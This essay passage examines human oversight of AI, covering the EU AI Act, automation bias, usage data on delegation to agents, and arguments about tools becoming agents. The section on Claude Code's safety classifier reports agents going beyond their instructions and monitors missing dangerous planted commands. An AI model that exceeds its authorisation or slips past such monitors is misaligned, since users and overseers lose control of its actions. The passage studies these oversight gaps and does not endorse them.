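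The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a related difficulty in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about using the COMPAS risk score in sentencing. The court allowed the score as long as judges used their own discretion. It then upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless.

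His second criticism is that human oversight lets agencies avoid blame for their algorithms. An agency can advertise an algorithm as better than people, then answer critics by saying that people make the decisions. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

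Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. The operators had switched off the pumps, but other people had designed the control room, and plant managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident. Elish argues that blame often falls on people according to how close they were to the accident, when it should depend on how much control they had. She does not claim that operators are blameless.

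Human oversight sometimes works. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the doctors who looked at videos of colorectal lesions with AI used its advice well more often than badly. Green's proposal allows for such cases because it requires evidence in each setting. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing, show that the planned form of oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. This would take time and money, and agencies might complete the paperwork mechanically, but it would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system.

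### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most important law to require human oversight of AI. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with oversight measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 14 is more specific than most of the policies Green reviewed, and its requirements match the conditions for effective control fairly well.

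| Condition | What overseers must be able to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Whether they have any view of the case apart from the system's |
| Time | Nothing specific | How many cases one person handles |
| Skill | Stay aware of automation bias | Whether they catch errors |
| Power | Disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Whether using that power costs them anything at work |

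Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A rule like that might have helped in Detroit. Its value depends on the two people making different mistakes, because two officers who both overrate the software would confirm the same wrong match.

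Green wrote about the Commission's draft, but his criticism applies to much of the final text. Under the law, overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. However, providers must also manage risks and meet accuracy standards, so a company cannot lawfully answer every complaint about a bad system by pointing to the person overseeing it.

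Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Regulators and companies therefore have more than a year to find out which forms of oversight work.

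### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have the operator decide before she sees the AI's answer. Vara's safety net does this by alerting radiologists only after they have read the images. Green considers this approach promising and cites two studies in which it improved people's use of algorithms. However, in the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did not end up more accurate than those who saw the AI first. The operator also has to do the whole job every time, so the AI saves her no work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load.

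Lighter prompts can also force some reflection, for example by making users wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested such designs on 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction would probably remove the most effective ones.

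Reflection can also become mechanical. Plants used to make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which Green lists among the measures that still need evaluation. If disagreeing takes a form and a signature while agreeing takes one click, the rule encourages the deference it should prevent. Agencies would avoid this by asking operators for a reason in a random sample of cases, whether they agree or disagree with the system.

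Showing the AI's uncertainty addresses the lack of information, since the operator can see where her attention is most useful. In the study of distorted photographs by Steyvers and colleagues, using both members' confidence made the combined answers much more accurate. But a statistical formula combined the answers, so the result shows how useful the information is, not whether people can use it. Confidence figures also don't protect against errors the system makes confidently. If the threshold for a warning is too low, the operator faces what Bainbridge called a proliferation of flashing red lights, which confuses more than it helps.

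The evidence is more striking for asking users for fewer but weightier approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from the content, because people reject even safe plans when they want something different. Still, users can evaluate a plan, while yet another permission request after dozens in an afternoon is mostly an interruption.

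If people are asked to approve fewer steps, something else must check the routine ones. Anthropic uses a second AI model, a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. Given the same planted commands as the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, about 5 per cent, so human review added almost nothing for those commands. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have stopped 943 in total.

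The classifier also makes mistakes, and no user is reviewing the agent's actions when it does. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In those it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic conceded that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

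Bainbridge proposed that operators preserve their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator where that is impossible. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies.

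In medicine, practice without AI may leave patients worse off. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with detection software and 36.7 per cent without it. By that estimate, on a day without the software, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per 100. But a three-month trial at her own hospital found no benefit from the software, so patients there would have lost nothing on a day without it.

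How much unaided practice doctors need is also uncertain. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, working without it about half the time did not prevent the fall. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". To test one, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unaided work and then compare what they find when the software is off.

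## How people and AI actually divide the work today

How much skill and control people keep when they work with AI depends partly on how much of the work they hand over. AI companies now publish data on this, but reporters have drawn very different conclusions from the data, and whether collaboration is the dominant way of using AI depends on what one counts. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) reported that businesses use AI more for automation than for collaboration. Four months later, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) drew a calmer conclusion from newer Anthropic data.

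### What "dominant" counts

Suppose two people work in a clinic's office. Amina writes letters to patients and asks a chatbot 12 separate questions during the day. Ben has a coding agent repair the booking website in one session. He gives it four prompts, and the agent takes ten actions in response to each, such as reading or editing a file.

Amina's use of the chatbot and Ben's use of the agent are equally common if we count people. Amina's leads by 12 to one in conversations, but the agent took 40 actions and the chatbot took none. The agent also leads in hours if it keeps running while Ben has lunch. Their relative value depends on what the letters and the repair are worth to the clinic.

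It is easy to mistake a share of requests for a share of companies. Semafor wrote that three-quarters of companies working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, used it for "full task delegation". The figure came from Anthropic's study of business use of its application programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. It probably describes requests better than companies, because one company can send millions of requests.

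Some AI has no operator. When somebody opens a web page, software typically runs an auction among advertisers and picks the winning ad before the page has finished loading. Engineers built the system and managers look at the totals, but nobody takes part in an individual auction. Systems like this make so many decisions that, if every decision counted equally, AI would make far more decisions without people than with them. These decisions belong in a count of how often people have a part in what AI does, but not in a study of how people and AI work together.

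### Five kinds of conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in 2025, on what people use Claude for. An AI model sorts a sample of conversations into five types, which Anthropic puts into two groups. The examples here are for a clinic letter.

| Type | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a task and adds little | She asks for a translation of the letter |
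| Feedback loop | Automation | The model does the task and the user reacts to the result | She asks for a draft, then for a friendlier one |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and the model rework the piece together | She rewrites the opening and asks for ideas for the rest |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants to understand something | She asks why a drug requires blood tests |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user has her own work checked | She asks whether her letter leaves anything out |

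"Augmentation" here means that the conversation was collaborative, whether or not the user did better than she would have alone.

"Feedback loop" is also a confusing name, because in this type the feedback goes from the person to the machine. Anthropic's example is a user who asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version. Calling this automation makes some sense, since the model writes every draft, but a user who sends an email back three times is judging and directing the work, which is close to task iteration. The balance between the two groups therefore depends partly on how the classifier treats borderline cases.

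Validation comes closest to feedback-only AI, because the person does the task and the machine comments on it. It resembles the early version of AI Consult, which gave feedback only when Penda's clinicians requested it. It is also rare, and accounted for only about 3 per cent of conversations in the first edition of the Index, in early 2025.

However, conversations in the automation group can also be feedback-only. If the AI translates a letter in an ordinary chat, for instance, the user still has to send it. Anthropic's types describe who does the work, but not who acts on the world.

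In its data for November 2025, Anthropic found that augmentation, in which people collaborate with the model, had risen to just over half of conversations on its chat website, Claude.ai. By February 2026 that share had risen slightly again, with small increases in validation and learning.

Anthropic describes Claude.ai as capturing consumer use and the API as capturing mostly business use. Automation dominated API traffic in November 2025, but its share fell sharply by February. Over the same months, a lot of coding moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API and splits one job into many small requests. This change in the mix of sampled requests could have lowered automation's share by itself, even if businesses weren't involving people more.

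*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues, sorts messages differently but has similar results. It found that about half of messages asked for information or advice, while about 40 per cent asked the chatbot to produce something, such as a text or a plan. At work, requests to produce something were more common. A request for advice leaves the task with the user, so this study also suggests that chat is split fairly evenly between helping people do things and doing things for them.

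### The same task in two products

How people divide the work also depends on the product. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic rated how much the model decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they wanted the same kind of output. For example, a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one prompt from a person in Claude Code.

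Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but this does not fully explain the gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the same class of model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision, though people who want to delegate may be more likely to choose Claude Code.

Experienced chat users delegate less to AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newer users to simply give it an instruction, and more likely to work on a task in several rounds. Their conversations also succeeded about four percentage points more often, after adjusting for the task, the model and other factors. These users may have learned to collaborate, but people who got poor results may also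 have stopped using Claude, leaving the successful ones in the sample.

People have a larger part when the work is measured by value, because they are more involved in the kinds of work that pay most. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, users took 1.53 times as many turns, and the model wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. An occupation's wage is only a rough guide to what a single conversation is worth, since a well-paid lawyer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a list.

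### What agents do between prompts

Conversations are a poor unit for measuring agents, which may take dozens of actions after one request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured turns and tool calls instead. A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command.

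The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the typical user was back in the conversation within a minute. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then shortened somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that it came partly from users growing more trusting or more ambitious. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy, though, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

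Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, but by 750 sessions they did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 per cent of turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems, or, in the terms used here, from being in the loop to being on the loop.

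The data clearly show that people approve less, but they are weaker evidence that people watch more. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing, so she has less need to interrupt. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent they had enough help to carry on alone. Many interruptions therefore steered the work or saved time, and are poor evidence of how often users would notice a dangerous command. When Anthropic tested this directly, as described earlier, few testers noticed the command.

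The agent also stops on its own, and on the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases), while only 11 per cent of stops were for approval or confirmation. Part of the human contribution therefore depends on the software detecting when a decision is needed.

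These figures predate Anthropic's switch to an automated check by default, so the share of sessions without manual approval is probably much higher now.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API by agents that thousands of customers had built. It estimated that 73 per cent of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8 per cent did something irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The 73 per cent is an upper bound. When the researchers checked the classifier's labels by hand, those marking no human involvement were nearly always right, but some of those marking human involvement were wrong. For example, a program that moderates messages processes text written by people who aren't directing it.

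Human involvement was also lower on harder work. The classifier found human involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Each tool call is counted separately, so an agent that edits 100 files counts 100 times, and long coding jobs have a large effect on the percentages. Software engineering made up nearly half of all the calls.

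### Who plans and who executes

A person who never approves a command may still decide what the agent builds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. It also classified each decision as planning (what to do and what counts as done) or execution (how to do it). When Ben repairs the booking website, deciding whether to correct existing bookings is planning, and deciding which file to change is execution.

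On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Whether that leaves the person in charge depends on how the decisions are counted. If a session had ten planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user with those shares would make seven planning decisions and eight execution decisions. She would set the direction but make only 15 of the 50 decisions. The count also gives every decision the same weight, although a small choice about how to store patients' names could matter more than the whole plan.

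A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions. The agent took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. When Anthropic studied its own engineers in 2025, the agent was completing about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about ten six months earlier.

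People who knew more about the task got more out of each prompt. The study rated users from novice to expert on the specific task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher.

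This suggests that the person adds something the agent lacks, but the measurement is partly circular. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, and it rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that goes badly can therefore make its user look like a novice. The comparison between professions has less of this problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else, so a background in programming made only a modest difference.

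The study left out non-interactive use, in which software calls the agent with nobody present. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. The 70 per cent figure therefore describes how the work is divided when a person is present, but doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Workplaces with more agents than people

The heaviest users of agents are the companies that make them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour the employees worked. In Anthropic's research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that total agent hours, including those of agents that run on their own, had already overtaken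 human hours in March.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 per cent of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, staff have built tools to monitor the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

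Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study by Wilmers and colleagues in the same way. He also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. This matters because an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so human attention is a costly bottleneck only if the extra output is worth having.

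The evidence that dividing work between people and AI is worthwhile is mixed. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose about fivefold, while deals closed per salesperson rose 1.7 times and invoices processed per accounts employee rose 1.4 times. Commits rose the most, but they are the measure furthest from a finished result, because one improvement can take one commit or ten. Sales may also have risen because more customers wanted the product.

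OpenAI has published similar figures. In September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every eight hours of human labour. People still set the priorities and assessed the results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

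OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates the share of all tasks that agents complete successfully without help. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures don't contradict September's, which is the share of successful tasks that needed help.

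The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Research task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Starting a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The question-answering and environment-building figures come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). It adds that agents were doing 5.7 days' worth of work per researcher each working day, and that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than a tenth ran at least 16. Someone who divides an eight-hour day evenly among four agents can give each at most two hours of attention, and someone with 16 can give each half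 an hour. That leaves little time for checking their work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

The researchers still claimed most of the ideas. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the first stage of training said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. People may overrate their own part in a success, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a record of who proposed what, but they fit the Claude Code study, in which people did most of the planning.

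### Ordinary offices

Few workplaces resemble Anthropic or OpenAI, where staff build the agents and can use them heavily. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* covers a broader sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations in May 2026. A third of the sessions dealt with business processes, such as combining scattered status updates into one report, and another 16 per cent with writing texts and slides. Software development accounted for less than 9 per cent.

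Anthropic calls much of this "the work around the work". A lawyer, for example, has an agent format and file documents so she has more time for legal analysis. Licklider hoped for a similar division of labour. But the categories only show what the agents worked on, not how closely the lawyer checked the filing or whether she spent the saved time on analysis.

Giving people an agent may also achieve less than changing their jobs to suit it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This matches Engelbart's argument that a new tool needs new methods and training. All the companies were Anthropic customers, and businesses that had tried AI and given it up might have given different accounts.

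Workers seem to want both collaboration and automation. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half wanted AI to take over the tedious parts of their jobs. The respondents were frequent users, about 30 per cent of them in computing and mathematical occupations, so they don't represent workers in general.

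### Which way the figures lean

Nearly all these numbers come from companies that sell AI. Axios points out that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that people remain in control, so adjusting every figure in the same direction wouldn't correct for its incentives.

The known errors bias the results in different directions. Leaving out non-interactive use makes people look more involved than they are across all uses of AI. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't see them, and missing that review would make people look less involved. Claude also made most of the classifications, and nobody outside the company can easily check them because the conversations are private. The broad contrasts, such as the one between chat and Claude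 Code, are therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Which arrangement leads

How common feedback-only AI is depends on how it is defined. If it means that the AI only writes text and the user decides what to do with it, it includes every chat without tools. This is still the most common way of knowingly using a chatbot by number of people, and probably by number of conversations, though this is an inference because Anthropic's five types don't separate chats in which the software changed something from chats in which it only wrote. If feedback-only AI means that the person does the task and the AI comments on it, as AI Consult does, it is a small part of chatbot use.

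In a slight majority of Claude.ai conversations, the person and the model collaborate in the broad sense of shaping the result together. API traffic in late 2025 showed no such majority. Even for Claude.ai, "dominant" is too strong a word, because a stricter definition of task iteration might remove the majority.

Supervised delegation, in which a person sets the task and an agent carries out most of the steps, is already the main way people code with agents, measured by actions or execution decisions. At Anthropic and in OpenAI's research organisation, it is also the main way measured by hours. People still make most of the decisions about what to do, but they can't read everything the agents produce, so their control increasingly depends on how they choose which work to check.

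## Whether the human contribution lasts as AI improves

People still make most of the planning decisions when they code with agents, but a better model might take those over too. Licklider expected machines to eventually surpass the human-machine partnership. Chess has the longest record of how the human contribution changes as programs improve, because strong players began teaming up with computers in the 1990s.

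### Chess teams of people and engines

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. A month later they played again in León, Spain, each with the help of a computer, and drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. He may be right, but six games are too few to be sure. The León match also didn't test a player with a computer against a computer alone.

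The most famous result came in 2005, in a "freestyle" chess tournament where players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that about 50 teams from 20 countries entered the qualifier, and grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main event. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the winning team, ZackS, as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers and commercial chess programs (engines). In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who also had computers and a strong colleague, by 2½ to 1½.

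Some of the grandmasters the amateurs faced were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, so without computers the amateurs could have expected about one point from every 317 games against those opponents.

The result is well documented, and ZackS finished ahead of Hydra, a chess supercomputer. But both sides in the final were people using engines, so it compared two ways of using engines, over only four games. It doesn't prove the common claim that weak players with a good method can beat both grandmasters and supercomputers.

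"Weak players" is also misleading. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Cramton and Stephen say they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each man analysed some of them, and then they compared the promising lines on different engines. They knew how each engine tended to judge different types of position, and Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of engine games. On move 23 of that game, they rejected the move that almost every engine preferred.

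The two men also used information that was not on the board. Dobrov had played his first few moves almost instantly but was now taking two or three minutes over each, so they concluded that he was not fully prepared for the opening. They played chess poorly without engines but were very good at working with them. How much their choices added is unknown, because the same engines did not play the same opponents without the men's help.

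Two years later, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), a 32-processor computer playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the stage that selected the ten finalists. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, places the turning point at about the same time. In his account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, weaker players mostly chose among the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. He gives no count of such games, so this sequence is less certain than the tournament results.

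*Software's Centaur Era* (2026) claims that teams of people and chess engines, called "centaurs", produced the best chess for decades after Deep Blue's victory. The 2007 result makes that doubtful, since a machine alone finished ahead of such teams within ten years of that victory. But the result comes from one qualifying stage, which is not enough to establish when the teams lost their advantage. Cramton later reached the final of the eighth tournament in the series, so people with engines could still compete.

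### What the draws in correspondence chess show

Correspondence chess should give a person the best chance to contribute, because players may think about a move for days and use any engine. In the world championship final that ended in October 2022, Jon Edwards of the United States won on tie-break with two wins and 14 draws. Of the 136 games, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. Excluding that player's games, 116 of 120 were draws.

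Even his losses may have had little to do with the chess itself. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* checked a couple of the lost games with the engine Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. In another thread, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, players discussed the next championship, which had produced 55 draws by November 2023. One player would not have been surprised if the whole event had only one win, caused by somebody miscopying an engine's move.

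Correspondence chess used to produce many more decisive games. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Today's draws are weak evidence that people no longer add anything, because stronger play produces fewer decisive games, whether the players are people or engines, as The Spectator notes. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect entrants will draw with or without human help. Edwards thinks that a person can still contribute long-range plans, such as where the pieces belong and which exchanges must come first. A fair test of that contribution would enter the same engine on the same hardware without a person, and would start the games from unbalanced positions, as a leading engine championship already does.

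Chess is also a narrow test. Both players see the whole board, the rules fix the goal, and a bad move injures nobody, so chess shows little beyond whether a person makes the moves more accurate. People may contribute in other ways in other kinds of work.

### Why Gwern expects tools to become agents

Karnofsky hoped that developers could keep powerful AI as a tool, which shows people its plans and leaves the action to them. Gwern's essay argues that such an arrangement would not last:

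1. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except report.
2. Waiting for a person slows the work down, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster.
3. A system that can act can also choose what to learn from. It can try something, see what happens and try something better.
4. The best agents will therefore be faster than the best tools and at least as intelligent, probably more so.
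5. Most people want results, not advice, and those who use agents will outcompete those who use tools.
6. So there will always be pressure to replace tools with agents.

The argument about speed relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one improvement can speed up a whole process. Let h be the share of the time that the person takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes k times faster. The whole process then becomes

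1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the program gets, decisions can never come more than twice as fast. At Anthropic, where agents spent 80 per cent of session time waiting for a person, an infinitely fast model would make a session only 1.25 times faster. Removing the waits would make it five times faster. However, the formula covers one job at a time, and a person who directs several agents at once loses less.

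The argument about learning is strongest for skills that nobody can pick up from a fixed set of examples. Gwern describes a robot arm learning to grip. A record of random arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, so a program that studied only the record would learn very little. A program that can try its best movement, see the result and adjust will improve. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

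But AlphaGo's practice games changed nothing outside a computer. A program can learn by acting in a simulation and afterwards only advise people, as chess engines do. This part of the argument therefore supports letting AI act during training, but it doesn't show that AI needs authority to act once it is in use. Learning this way is harder in medicine, where no simulator can replace trying a treatment on patients. Even there, software could propose the trial and doctors could run it, though more slowly.

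Gwern also doubts that tools stay tools. He points out that many drivers blindly follow routes from Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool. This changes the traffic, and the drivers' phones send the new traffic data back to Google. He assumes that Google also constantly experiments on its users to increase use of the service. On this view, the system already acts on the roads through the drivers, and it matters little that it doesn't control the cars directly.

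The claim about competition has the most support, at least where speed decides who wins. Gwern argues that competition favors autonomous AI, but he doesn't predict when it will replace people, and he accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI must be a single agent. He expects "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. One of these tasks is developing new services, so together the services could become as capable as any single agent. Companies could still build agents, but progress would not depend on them.

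Drexler agrees with much of what Gwern says about speed. He expects competition to push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He argues that strategic decisions are different because they usually leave time to think and mistakes do more harm. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so a leader gains little by giving up the choice. Where events might require a fast response, she can approve a plan in advance, as governments do with nuclear strategy.

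One of Drexler's examples is biomedical research. AI systems could do the laboratory work, the analysis and much of the management. People would still oversee experiments on patients and the allocation of money, partly because the law requires it. Drexler regards this oversight as part of the task rather than a delay, since the purpose of the research is to give people what they want.

Drexler's argument makes it plausible that people will keep the authority to choose, but less plausible that their choices will matter much. He suggests that a decision maker under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice. If she understands none of the options, whoever or whatever wrote the menu has made most of the decision. Drexler also concedes that competition could favour systems whose suggestions are appealing but harmful, and he compares them to news that spreads whether or not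 it is true.

People still do most of the planning in Claude Code, so its division of labour resembles his forecast so far. The resemblance would end if users began to accept the agent's plans as readily as they accept its individual commands.

### Incentives and the Turing Trap

Gwern treats the pressure towards autonomy as nearly inevitable, but the Stanford economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that much of it comes from incentives that people could change. He distinguishes AI that replaces human labour from AI that lets people do new things. The trap in his title is a society in which machines have replaced most workers, who then lack the bargaining power to claim a share of the wealth.

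He thinks three groups have too much reason to choose replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine into an existing task and measure the saving, which is easier than redesigning the business. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If two companies each made a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, the one without employees would generate far less tax.

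Brynjolfsson illustrates what replacement misses by imagining that engineers had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had free pottery and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. He argues that most economic value comes from new things rather than cheaper versions of old ones. New things also create new kinds of work. According to research he cites by David Autor, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

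This is a good reason to expect that people could have useful work for longer than a count of automated tasks suggests. It does not show that they will, because a future AI might do the new tasks too. Brynjolfsson warns that past performance does not guarantee future results. He also cites his 2018 research, which found no occupation among 950 in which machine learning could do every task, but that research predates the current language models.

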